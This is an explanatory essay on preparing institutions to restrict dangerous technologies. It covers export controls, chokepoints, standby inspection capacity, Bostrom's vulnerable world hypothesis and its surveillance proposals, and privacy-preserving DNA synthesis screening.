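# Preparing institutions to restrict dangerous technologies at low cost to wealth and freedom

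## What it means to restrict a technology, and what preparation adds

Governments restrict a technology when they limit who may make, own, sell or use it, or learn how it works. Many countries restrict enriched uranium, the ingredients of nerve agents, dangerous pathogens and advanced computer chips. These restrictions are meant to slow proliferation, the spread of a technology, or of the ability to use it, to more states, groups or individuals. They cost money, prevent some good uses of the technology and reduce freedom somewhat. The size of these losses depends partly on what a government had in place before it decided to act, such as laws, records, trained inspectors and working instruments.

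Limiting the spread of a technology in peacetime is a fairly recent practice, which Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, dates to the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945. Earlier rules mostly dealt with conduct in war. In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to ban the use of projectile weapons by and against Christians, and the 1899 Hague Convention outlawed poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and bullets that expand in the body. The first plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, but states later agreed on rules against the spread of nuclear weapons and on conventions against making or holding biological and chemical ones. Writing about autonomous weapons, Trager gives a practical reason to limit spread, which is that taking a capability away from many actors may be much harder than keeping them from getting it.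 States can still break these agreements, as the Soviet Union did on a large scale with the biological convention. Trager thinks that convention did good all the same, but admits that nobody can be very sure what states would have built without it.

### What a government can restrict

Nearly every technology that governments try to restrict is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so restricting the harm also restricts some of the benefit. Official definitions are narrower, and they differ. European export law, as reproduced by EU Monitor, counts an item as dual-use if it has both civil and military uses, and adds items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts this focus on items with a definition from biology in a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report, which focused on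 whether people use a technology for human betterment or for bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included accidents. The choice of definition matters in practice because a list of items can be used to stop a machine tool at the border, but may miss a risky experiment that uses only ordinary equipment.

Restrictions can apply to materials, equipment, services, knowledge or skilled people, and one law may cover several of these. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, EU rules cover nuclear materials, lasers and computers, as well as software, brokering and technical assistance. Under these rules, a researcher who emails controlled technology abroad counts as an exporter.

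Materials and equipment are the easiest to control, because someone has to supply them and an inspector can count them. But equipment gets cheaper. Robert Rosner, in the preface to Harris's volume, observes that by 2016 a well-funded terrorist group could afford a complete workshop for high-precision, computer-controlled manufacturing. Offering a machine's use as a service lets people benefit from it without having the machine itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them cloud computing instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

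Knowledge is harder to restrict because people can copy it. Barnett estimates that the trained parameters of the leading open AI models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett also considers tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which is easier because fairly few people can advance the field. But some of them could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and monitoring researchers would lose most of its effect if AI systems could do the research themselves.

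A chokepoint is a scarce input or service that nearly every dangerous use requires and that few suppliers control. Fissile material is the clearest example. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either in quantity takes large, costly plants that few states have.

A restriction can leave most people alone if there is a chokepoint to control. Campaigners for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) make this argument in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They say a ban need not intrude on the average person any more than nuclear controls do, as long as a leading AI system needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips. They also allow that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years, and enforcing the same ban would then mean monitoring laptops.

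### Four kinds of cost

People who argue about the cost of a control often mean different costs. Direct spending is the easiest to count, and it includes inspectors' salaries, the licensing office, and the paperwork required of firms. A European exporter, for example, has to identify the end user of a controlled item and keep detailed records for five years.

Lost beneficial use is much harder to see, because no one records the benefits that an unbuilt power station would have brought. Winter and Bullock (2026) use nuclear power as an example in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They think it likely that hundreds of thousands of people have died early from air pollution that nuclear energy would have prevented if regulation had not made it so expensive. They show no calculation, and the number depends on how much of a reactor's price one attributes to regulation. But even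 a fraction of those deaths would be a far greater loss than the money spent on any inspectorate.

Restrictions also reduce people's privacy and their freedom to research, publish and trade. Most of this loss falls on people who never meant any harm. Rosner reports considerable opposition among biologists to any limit on access to research findings, even those that could lead to great harm.

The controlling body may also abuse its powers by turning them on other people or using them for other ends. The harm from such abuse depends on who holds office later, whereas privacy is lost even when a control works as its designers intended. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible powers over AI, but they grant that it is reasonable to worry about giving unaccountable bureaucracies significant authority over such an important technology. They propose keeping the delegated powers narrow and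 having Congress and the White House oversee the agency. They acknowledge that this is a partial answer, and it does little to address the risk of abuse by the White House itself.

### Whether security has to cost liberty

Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution and Gabriella Blum of Harvard Law School argue that a gain in security need not reduce freedom. Their book, *The Future of Violence*, is about technologies that let almost anyone attack anyone else from anywhere. At its launch, recorded in Brookings' *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (2015), Wittes said that if liberty and security sat on opposite ends of a scale, Somalia should be the freest country in the world and North Korea the safest. Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People* reports that he and Blum want more surveillance, provided that there are checks, such as a guarantee that it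 does not discriminate.

Wittes made the argument at greater length in Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance*, where he describes liberty and security as a "hostile symbiosis" in which each depends on the other but, in excess, can threaten it. The paper cites Bruce Schneier, who points to door locks, tall fences and reinforced cockpit doors, which protect people without collecting information about them. In his view, security affects privacy only when it depends on identity. The paper also cites Laura Donohue, who warns that stopping microbiologists from publishing may weaken a country's response to both natural outbreaks and biological attacks, leaving the public with less liberty and less security.

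The line about Somalia and North Korea refutes only the crude version of the trade-off. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whom Wittes treats as its boldest defenders, hold that liberty and security conflict at a frontier, where a government can no longer increase one without reducing the other. Short of the frontier, it can increase both. As Wittes notes, the disagreement is therefore largely about how far governments are from the frontier. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, replying at the Brookings launch, accepted much of the argument but insisted that some conflicts are real. Governments often make surveillance easier by weakening the communications systems that everyone relies on. He also pointed out that the United States could prevent most of its 30,000 or more road deaths a year with automatic speeding tickets and a breathalyser in every ignition, but that most people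 would refuse the loss of freedom. Much of the work on preparation is an attempt to find measures that, like cockpit doors, improve security without reducing liberty, and to find them before an emergency leaves no time to look.

### Restriction and groundwork

A restriction forbids something or attaches conditions to it now, while preparation changes what a government could do later, and how quickly and precisely it could act. Barnett makes this distinction explicitly, describing the measures in *The Closing Window* as infrastructure that would make restraint possible, not as a halt to AI development. Winter and Bullock make it too, although they disagree with Barnett about much else. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an eventual halt, whereas Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI development would be bad policy. Both papers nonetheless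 recommend that governments start preparing now.

Groundwork comes in several kinds:

- Legal authority, ideally in a form that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system.
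- Registries of who holds what, such as a record of stockpiles of AI chips.
- Inspectors. Barnett suggests posting them permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors.
- Technical standards, for example a rule that a new chip must confirm its location in order to run.
- Tested tools. Inspectors would need a way to tell whether chips are training a new model or merely running an old one, and Barnett says that work on this has to get beyond prototypes.
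- International agreements, along with the routine exchanges of information that make one easier to reach.

The main argument for preparing early is that preparation is slow. Winter and Bullock say that hiring scarce experts, setting up secure information channels and drafting lawful powers take years. A government without these can still act, but more bluntly. Barnett describes what might happen if states agreed to stop dangerous AI training but did not trust the tools for monitoring chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but this would also end all the useful work those chips were doing. In that case, money spent beforehand on monitoring tools would preserve a great deal of that benefit.

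Limited evidence suggests that governments are unprepared for AI crises. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of crisis scenarios and rated whether officials could use particular government capabilities, such as containing a model already in use, in time without specific preparation. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that officials could not. The results were somewhat better for crises involving biology or cyberattacks, because existing institutions could do part of the work. However, these are the team's own ratings and cover only 13 of its 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the study is more a demonstration of a method than a measurement of preparedness.

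Mengesha and colleagues also give an example of preparing for the wrong threat. Pandemic influenza ranked first on the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

Some preparation is also a burden in itself. The reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for AI developers would have been a light one. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. Two of Barnett's proposals, export controls on chipmaking equipment and limits on chip sales to small buyers, would be much heavier. They are meant to prepare for a later restriction, but they would already restrict a small company that wants to own its chips.

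### Standby capacity

Some groundwork creates standby capacity for emergencies, a means of restriction that is built and tested in advance but used little or not at all until a stated trigger occurs. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating, and inspectors must be ready to go anywhere in the world. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, has rehearsed such an inspection, starting with a mock request at its headquarters in The Hague and continuing at an undisclosed site in Thailand (OPCW, 2011). Member states have told its staff to maintain "a high standard of readiness", and the Director-General was still reporting on that duty in OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2023).

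No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, from 1997, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating. But requesting an inspection means publicly accusing another government, and a government can have diplomatic reasons never to make such a request.

The treaty banning nuclear test explosions goes further, since much of its machinery exists although the treaty is not yet in force. Its network for detecting explosions had 301 of 321 planned stations installed by June 2025, according to CTBTO (2025), the organisation that runs it, and these stations already work. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, and each will then need a state's request and the Executive Council's approval, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*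 explains. Keeping an inspection team in practice is difficult. The CTBTO held full field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and planned a third in Sri Lanka for 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). That exercise did not go ahead as planned, and CTBTO (2026) gives Namibia as the host for 2026, at least twelve years after the last one.

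*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. Barnett and Scher think even people who see no need for a halt should agree that humanity ought to have this ability. That seems hasty, because a switch also gives power to whoever controls it. They themselves rate the plan's risk of a bad lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium, and its other major risks as low.

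There are four competing views on what to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that states need a general capacity to stop individuals and small groups from causing a catastrophe, whatever technology they use. Others would check only a few inputs, such as orders for synthetic DNA, with tools that protect the customer's privacy. A third group, focused on AI, would track the chips and prepare for an emergency slowdown. A fourth expects dangerous capabilities to spread in any case and would put the effort into adapting to them. These groups disagree about whether chokepoints last long enough to be worth controlling, how much controls reduce wealth and freedom, and whether powers held in reserve stay in reserve. They also disagree about when to act, since a technology is easiest to control early, when people know least about its harms, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

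## The case for building general preventive capacity in advance

Most controls deal with a technology that officials already know to be dangerous, but Nick Bostrom's concern in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is technologies that nobody has thought of yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck, since nobody has been particularly careful.

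### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need scarce fissile material. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

In this version, Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep it secret. He can ask other physicists to stop publishing, but they are unlikely to agree without a reason, and giving the reason spreads the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the displaced students would try to guess the secret. Some would work it out and tell their friends. Even if nobody in America leaked it, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

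The government could then try to remove the ingredients by banning glassmaking and seizing batteries, but it could hardly do without metal, and some people would hide what they had. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In the scenario he calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, and the authorities enforce the bans with paid informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic one, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

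### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis, in its loose form, is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilisation that "sufficiently exits" what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

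- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
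- Diverse motivations. A large population of people and states has the usual human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15% was nearly 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he is looking for the point at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks region-wide destruction would be enough.

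Whether a technology crosses this line depends on both how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines that a semi-skilled team of five could build one small nuclear device after a year's work. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. At the other extreme, in his "easy nukes" scenario, no single attacker could destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter, which in 2019 would have meant over 7,700 people.

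### Why narrower measures would not be enough

Bostrom accepts that several milder responses would help against particular dangers, but he rejects each of them because he wants a general solution that would work against any dangerous technology people might invent.

Halting all technological development would require an end to invention almost everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He favours slowing selected technologies instead. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a slightly lower price for nuclear energy could hardly make up for a weaker barrier to proliferation. He would also speed up protective work such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. This policy, which he calls differential technological development, allows more time to prepare but does not solve the problem if no adequate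 defence is ever found.

Secrecy fails for the same reasons that Szilard failed. Even perfect censorship would not stop other scientists from making the same discovery independently. Bostrom thinks that scientists' attempts to censor themselves have been half-hearted, and that the argument over publishing bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results. He acknowledges that a successful attempt at secrecy might never appear in the public record.

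Restricting materials and equipment works well when there is a chokepoint, such as fissile material, but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries were in the thought experiment. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught or killed, and a few of them can do enormous harm with a sufficiently destructive weapon. Risk assessment helps only if someone acts on it, and caution mainly helps against accidents, provided less careful people do not take up the work that careful people decline.

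Another possibility is to reduce the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving this group would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose that a new weapon lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom treats one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everybody as roughly equally likely death tolls per attacker. That range covers nearly four factors of ten, and so does the range of how many attackers it would take to devastate the world. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the old number was enough and the new one is not. Since a halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, the chance of that is about 0.3 divided by four, or 8%. The result depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, for which Bostrom gives no evidence beyond general uncertainty.

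### What policing and governance would add

After setting these measures aside, Bostrom turns to the semi-anarchic condition itself. With extremely effective preventive policing, a state could intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction, whatever the method. It would not need to know in advance which technologies were dangerous, and people could keep using ordinary materials such as glass and batteries.

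Domestic policing does not address dangers that come from states. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines. Whoever struck first would escape retaliation, so mutual fear could push both sides towards war even if neither wanted it. He also imagines global warming several times worse than it is, where each state would gain by leaving emissions cuts to others. Both situations lack a body that can make states keep to an agreement.

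Some dangers would require both strict controls within countries and the power to impose them on countries that refuse. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Such a country might be well run and refuse surveillance because its constitution protects privacy, but Bostrom still compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would then have grounds to force it to adopt controls. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could hold the power to compel, and its methods need not be fully legitimate. This makes the proposal much harder to accept than one for better policing within a democracy.

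### The "High-tech Panopticon" and its price

Bostrom illustrates what intensive surveillance might look like with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones point in all directions and continuously upload encrypted video and audio. Software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government could use such a system for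 other purposes.

He suggests that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1% of world GDP. Whether that was true in 2019 depends on the measure of GDP, which he does not state. With a world population of about 7.7 billion, the annual bill would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), but about 0.8% at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By 2025, with about 8.2 billion people and world output of about $117 trillion at market rates, the share had fallen to just under 1% on that measure too.

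Market rates are the better guide for cameras, chips and data storage, which countries buy at international prices, while purchasing power is more relevant to local wages. The burden would also fall more unevenly than either average suggests. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 per person is 14% of GDP. Because the system only works if it covers everyone, richer countries would have to pay for much of it.

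The $140 figure, which is a hypothetical price rather than an estimate, is more doubtful. At that price, the budget for monitoring a thousand people would be $140,000 a year. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, who at $35,000 each would use the entire budget and leave nothing for the tags. The price is plausible only if software does nearly all the monitoring and rarely raises a false alarm.

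Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He may be right about public budgets, but this leaves out the loss of privacy, which most people would probably consider the main drawback.

### The argument from lead time

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to wait until a real danger appears. Bostrom's reply is the part of the paper that bears most directly on preparation:

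1. The warning could be very short. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, governments would have days or even hours.
2. Construction is slow. He expects a system like the panopticon to take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.
3. If the warning is shorter than the construction time, a government that waits for the warning will finish too late. The capacity has to exist beforehand.
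4. A government could build the capacity and then hold back from using it to anything like its full extent, which would make it a standby capacity.

Bostrom makes the same point about international agreements, which can take decades to negotiate. The superpowers achieved only limited disarmament after several decades of effort, even though both accepted that nuclear war was a real danger and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Agreement on a new danger could be even harder to reach if governments could not explain the danger publicly without revealing how to cause it.

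He admits that even an idle system could make oppression more likely, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests a partial safeguard, structured transparency, under which several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

The argument is valid, but its strength depends on how likely a very short warning is, and Bostrom gives no estimate. He also describes a slower case, in which a black-ball technology at first needs special equipment and expertise, and several years pass before an ordinary person can master it. Meanwhile, screening the staff of a few laboratories could give governments time to build more lasting controls. If most dangers arrive this way, the case for building a panopticon in advance is much weaker.

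Keeping surveillance on standby also raises a practical difficulty that he does not discuss. Surveillance software becomes reliable through use. If a government left the tags in a warehouse, it would not find out how often the system missed plotters or flagged innocent people. If it tested the system on the public to find out, the system would no longer be in reserve.

### What Bostrom does not claim

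Bostrom claims only to have found one considerable reason in favour of these capacities, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not conclude that governments should build mass surveillance or a world government. He says almost nothing about the possible downsides because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence to mean that they are minor.

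In his summary of policy implications, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that "democratize" mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He leaves open whether such inventions exist and whether the protection would justify the surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, insists that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biological invention could kill billions in a single malicious use, but that reading is too generous.

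His practical advice is much more modest. He suggests starting with the fields where a black ball seems most likely, especially biotechnology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. He regards these as partial measures that may not last. They may still be the most useful part of the paper for readers who doubt its larger hypothesis.

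### Designs meant to preserve liberty

The panopticon watches people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, once sketched a general scheme that would keep track of things instead. He described it as off the cuff, on a topic he had not yet thought about much. He called any technology available in 2016 "basic" and anything later "advanced". People would have complete liberty with basic technology and considerable liberty with advanced technology, but attackers could not use the advanced technology of law-abiding society to help them destroy things. To achieve this, he wanted to "tag" objects so that three conditions hold:

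- Every object that embodies advanced technology, and that law-abiding citizens had any part in making, carries a tag.
- Anything that people make with the help of a tagged object also carries a tag.
- Tagged objects are not destructive, in the sense of being much more useful to someone who wants to destroy.

The law could secure the first condition fairly easily if tagging were cheap. The other two are harder. Christiano began with what he called the most brutish way to meet them, in which a government agency keeps control of all advanced objects. Anyone who hands over an object receives a title to it and can tell the agency how to use it. The agency complies unless the use would be destructive or threaten its monopoly. An owner who wanted to run a factory in Nevada with advanced machines would have to pay the agency to defend the site.

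Christiano saw serious faults in this version. It gives the agency an objectionable amount of power and could add a large cost to every use of advanced technology. To work, it also requires the agency to understand the consequences of what owners ask it to do, which adds expense and intrusion. He hoped AI could help. If software did the work of the bureaucracy, a democratic process might control the agency without depending on officials. Engineers might also design some objects so that they could do little damage, so nobody would need to keep physical hold of them.

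If tagging worked, a future attacker would be little better off than one in 2016. Developing advanced technology independently would take more coordination than terrorist groups can manage, and anything made with tagged tools would itself be tagged. But the scheme offers no protection against dangerous discoveries that need only basic technology, such as "easy nukes". It therefore covers fewer threats than Bostrom's proposal, but it leaves people alone in most of their lives.

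In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a physicist at the Astera Institute, asks whether a surveillance system could protect liberty and still detect catastrophic plots, though he finds Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are other ways out. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, he says, so designers have many obvious improvements left to try. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees, mathematically proven where possible. He offers no design, so this is still a research question and doesn't yet answer those who fear the panopticon.

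### Whether a black ball exists

Nielsen has also done more than most to examine whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he writes that nobody knows of one today, but he expects that people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions. In *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk, he considers it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would find such recipes.

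His reasons are mostly about how badly people have judged what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that, without modern physics, it does seem absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city. Energy is no obstacle either. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, and that a large modern bomb costs only about $8,000 per kilotonne.

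He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain in a thin inert coating. The inhabitants would never have seen fire and would have no reason to suspect it was possible. Once they understood enough chemistry, a single person could start a fire that consumed carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Even if it is right, the example shows only that a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it, not how often that happens.

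Nielsen thinks the fact that a catastrophe hasn't happened by chance is weak evidence that one would be hard to cause deliberately. Billions of years of accidents have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the physics can search in the right place.

It is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter, because the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies. As Nielsen notes, even a catastrophic invention would not prove that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if policing and governance stay as they are, and he allows for a continuum of positions in between. He later preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. The answer depends on circumstances as well as physics,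 since the same pathogen might devastate one population but barely affect one that is already immune.

Nielsen believes that people's answers depend largely on their training. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce very surprising results, while economists have less feel for what may remain undiscovered in the physical world. This may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right. Bostrom's argument is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and estimates of that probability currently rest on informed intuition.

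In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random draw and then tries to police the results. Ćirković would try to use research rather than intuition to map which technologies lead to which others and where the dangerous ones lie, so that governments could steer away from them. His objection is a little unfair to Bostrom, whose proposal to slow some technologies and speed up others already assumes that people can partly foresee the risks. The mapping would also run into Szilard's dilemma, because a good map of dangerous technologies would be very useful to anyone who wanted to develop one. But even a rough, closely held map could show whether governments were likely to have days or years of warning.

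### How many people want a catastrophe

Critics also question the other premise, the apocalyptic residual. Very few people want to destroy civilisation. Most terrorists have political aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with them or partly satisfy them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer, and probably less capable and less well connected. They also seldom have the knowledge and means an attack would require. It already seems possible to do terrible things, yet catastrophes on this scale have not happened. Either they are harder to cause than they look, or the people who want them are less competent than one might fear, or existing precautions work better than Bostrom suggests.

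Bostrom has an answer to much of this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Their limited competence protected the world because such weapons are hard to make, but the hypothesis is about what happens when they become easy to make. The rarity of such attacks so far is therefore weak evidence about how many there would be then. It is still a reason to doubt any confident estimate of how many people would try, and Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million has no data behind it. The exact figure hardly matters for a pathogen that could kill billions in one release, but it matters a good deal for "easy nukes", where the devastation would require hundreds of separate attackers.

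The number of such people may also depend on how governments behave. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates a significant part of the residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, radicalises more people and so makes the world more vulnerable. He would spend more on deradicalisation and on keeping totalitarian movements weak.

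A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim, and Ćirković doesn't count real cases. Bostrom's own arithmetic also limits the effect in both directions. If halving the residual removes only about 8% of the risk, doubling it adds only about as much, and a surveillance system that stopped most attackers would still leave the world safer. The circle is a serious objection if the system is mediocre, because it would then create new enemies and miss many of them.

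## The case for checking a few inputs while protecting privacy

Bostrom's panopticon would have to watch everyone, because its purpose is to stop weapons that nobody has foreseen. Others start from a known danger and look for an input that anyone would need to cause it. They would check only the customers who buy that input, and those customers would ideally reveal nothing except that their order is harmless. Bostrom counts such checks as partial measures, but their supporters hope that a good one could make broad surveillance unnecessary for the dangers it covers.

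Synthetic DNA is the most developed example. A customer sends a supplier a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier makes the matching molecule and mails it back. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but in 2002 microbiologists also used it to build poliovirus from scratch. That cost $300,000, and the materials would now cost under $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work.

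The Sentinel staff and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost anyone who wanted to engineer a pandemic virus would need synthetic DNA. Suppliers can also infer a good deal about an order's purpose from the sequence, which may be recognisable as part of smallpox or as the gene for a fluorescent protein, whereas petri dishes could be for anything. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, so there are only about 200 suppliers, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. Better ways of joining short fragments are already eroding this last advantage.

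### Structured transparency

A DNA sequence can be a valuable trade secret, so a company may object to showing its orders to an outside inspector. The inspector also has to keep its list of dangerous sequences secret, because a complete list would be useful to an attacker. Structured transparency is a general approach to such problems. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

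They divide the idea into five components, which they illustrate with a posted letter:

- Input privacy lets people process information that they cannot see. The envelope lets a postal service deliver a letter without reading it.
- Output privacy stops the recipient from working out more than the sender meant to share. The writer leaves sensitive details out of the letter.
- Input verification shows that the information comes from a trusted source, as a signature does.
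- Output verification shows that the processing was done properly. A wax seal proves that nobody tampered with the letter on the way.
- Flow governance guarantees that nobody can change the arrangement without the proper authority. Trask and colleagues compare it to sending the letter in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

Checking inputs and protecting privacy are hard to do together with only paper and locks. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Information also tends to come in bundles. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the bar's staff everything else on the card. People can hire a trusted intermediary to look at the whole bundle and report one fact, but then the intermediary knows everything in it, and someone has to watch the intermediary. Trask and colleagues think cryptography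 can do much to address the bundling and oversight problems, although they accept that nobody will ever fully solve the copying problem. They don't address what the rules should be, which communities will disagree about.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

SecureDNA is a free screening system from a Swiss foundation of the same name, which launched it in late 2022. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it handles an order:

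1. The supplier's software cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces, or windows, of 30 or 42 letters. A gene of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30. The software also translates the DNA into protein and cuts that into windows of 20 amino acids.
2. It converts each window into a number with a hash function, a fixed rule that is easy to apply and very hard to reverse. It then "blinds" the number by scrambling it with a random secret of its own.
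3. Several key servers each apply their share of a secret key to the blinded number and send back the result.
4. The supplier's software combines the replies and removes its own scrambling, which leaves a keyed hash of the window.
5. It sends the keyed hashes to a database that holds the hazard list in the same form, and the database looks for exact matches.
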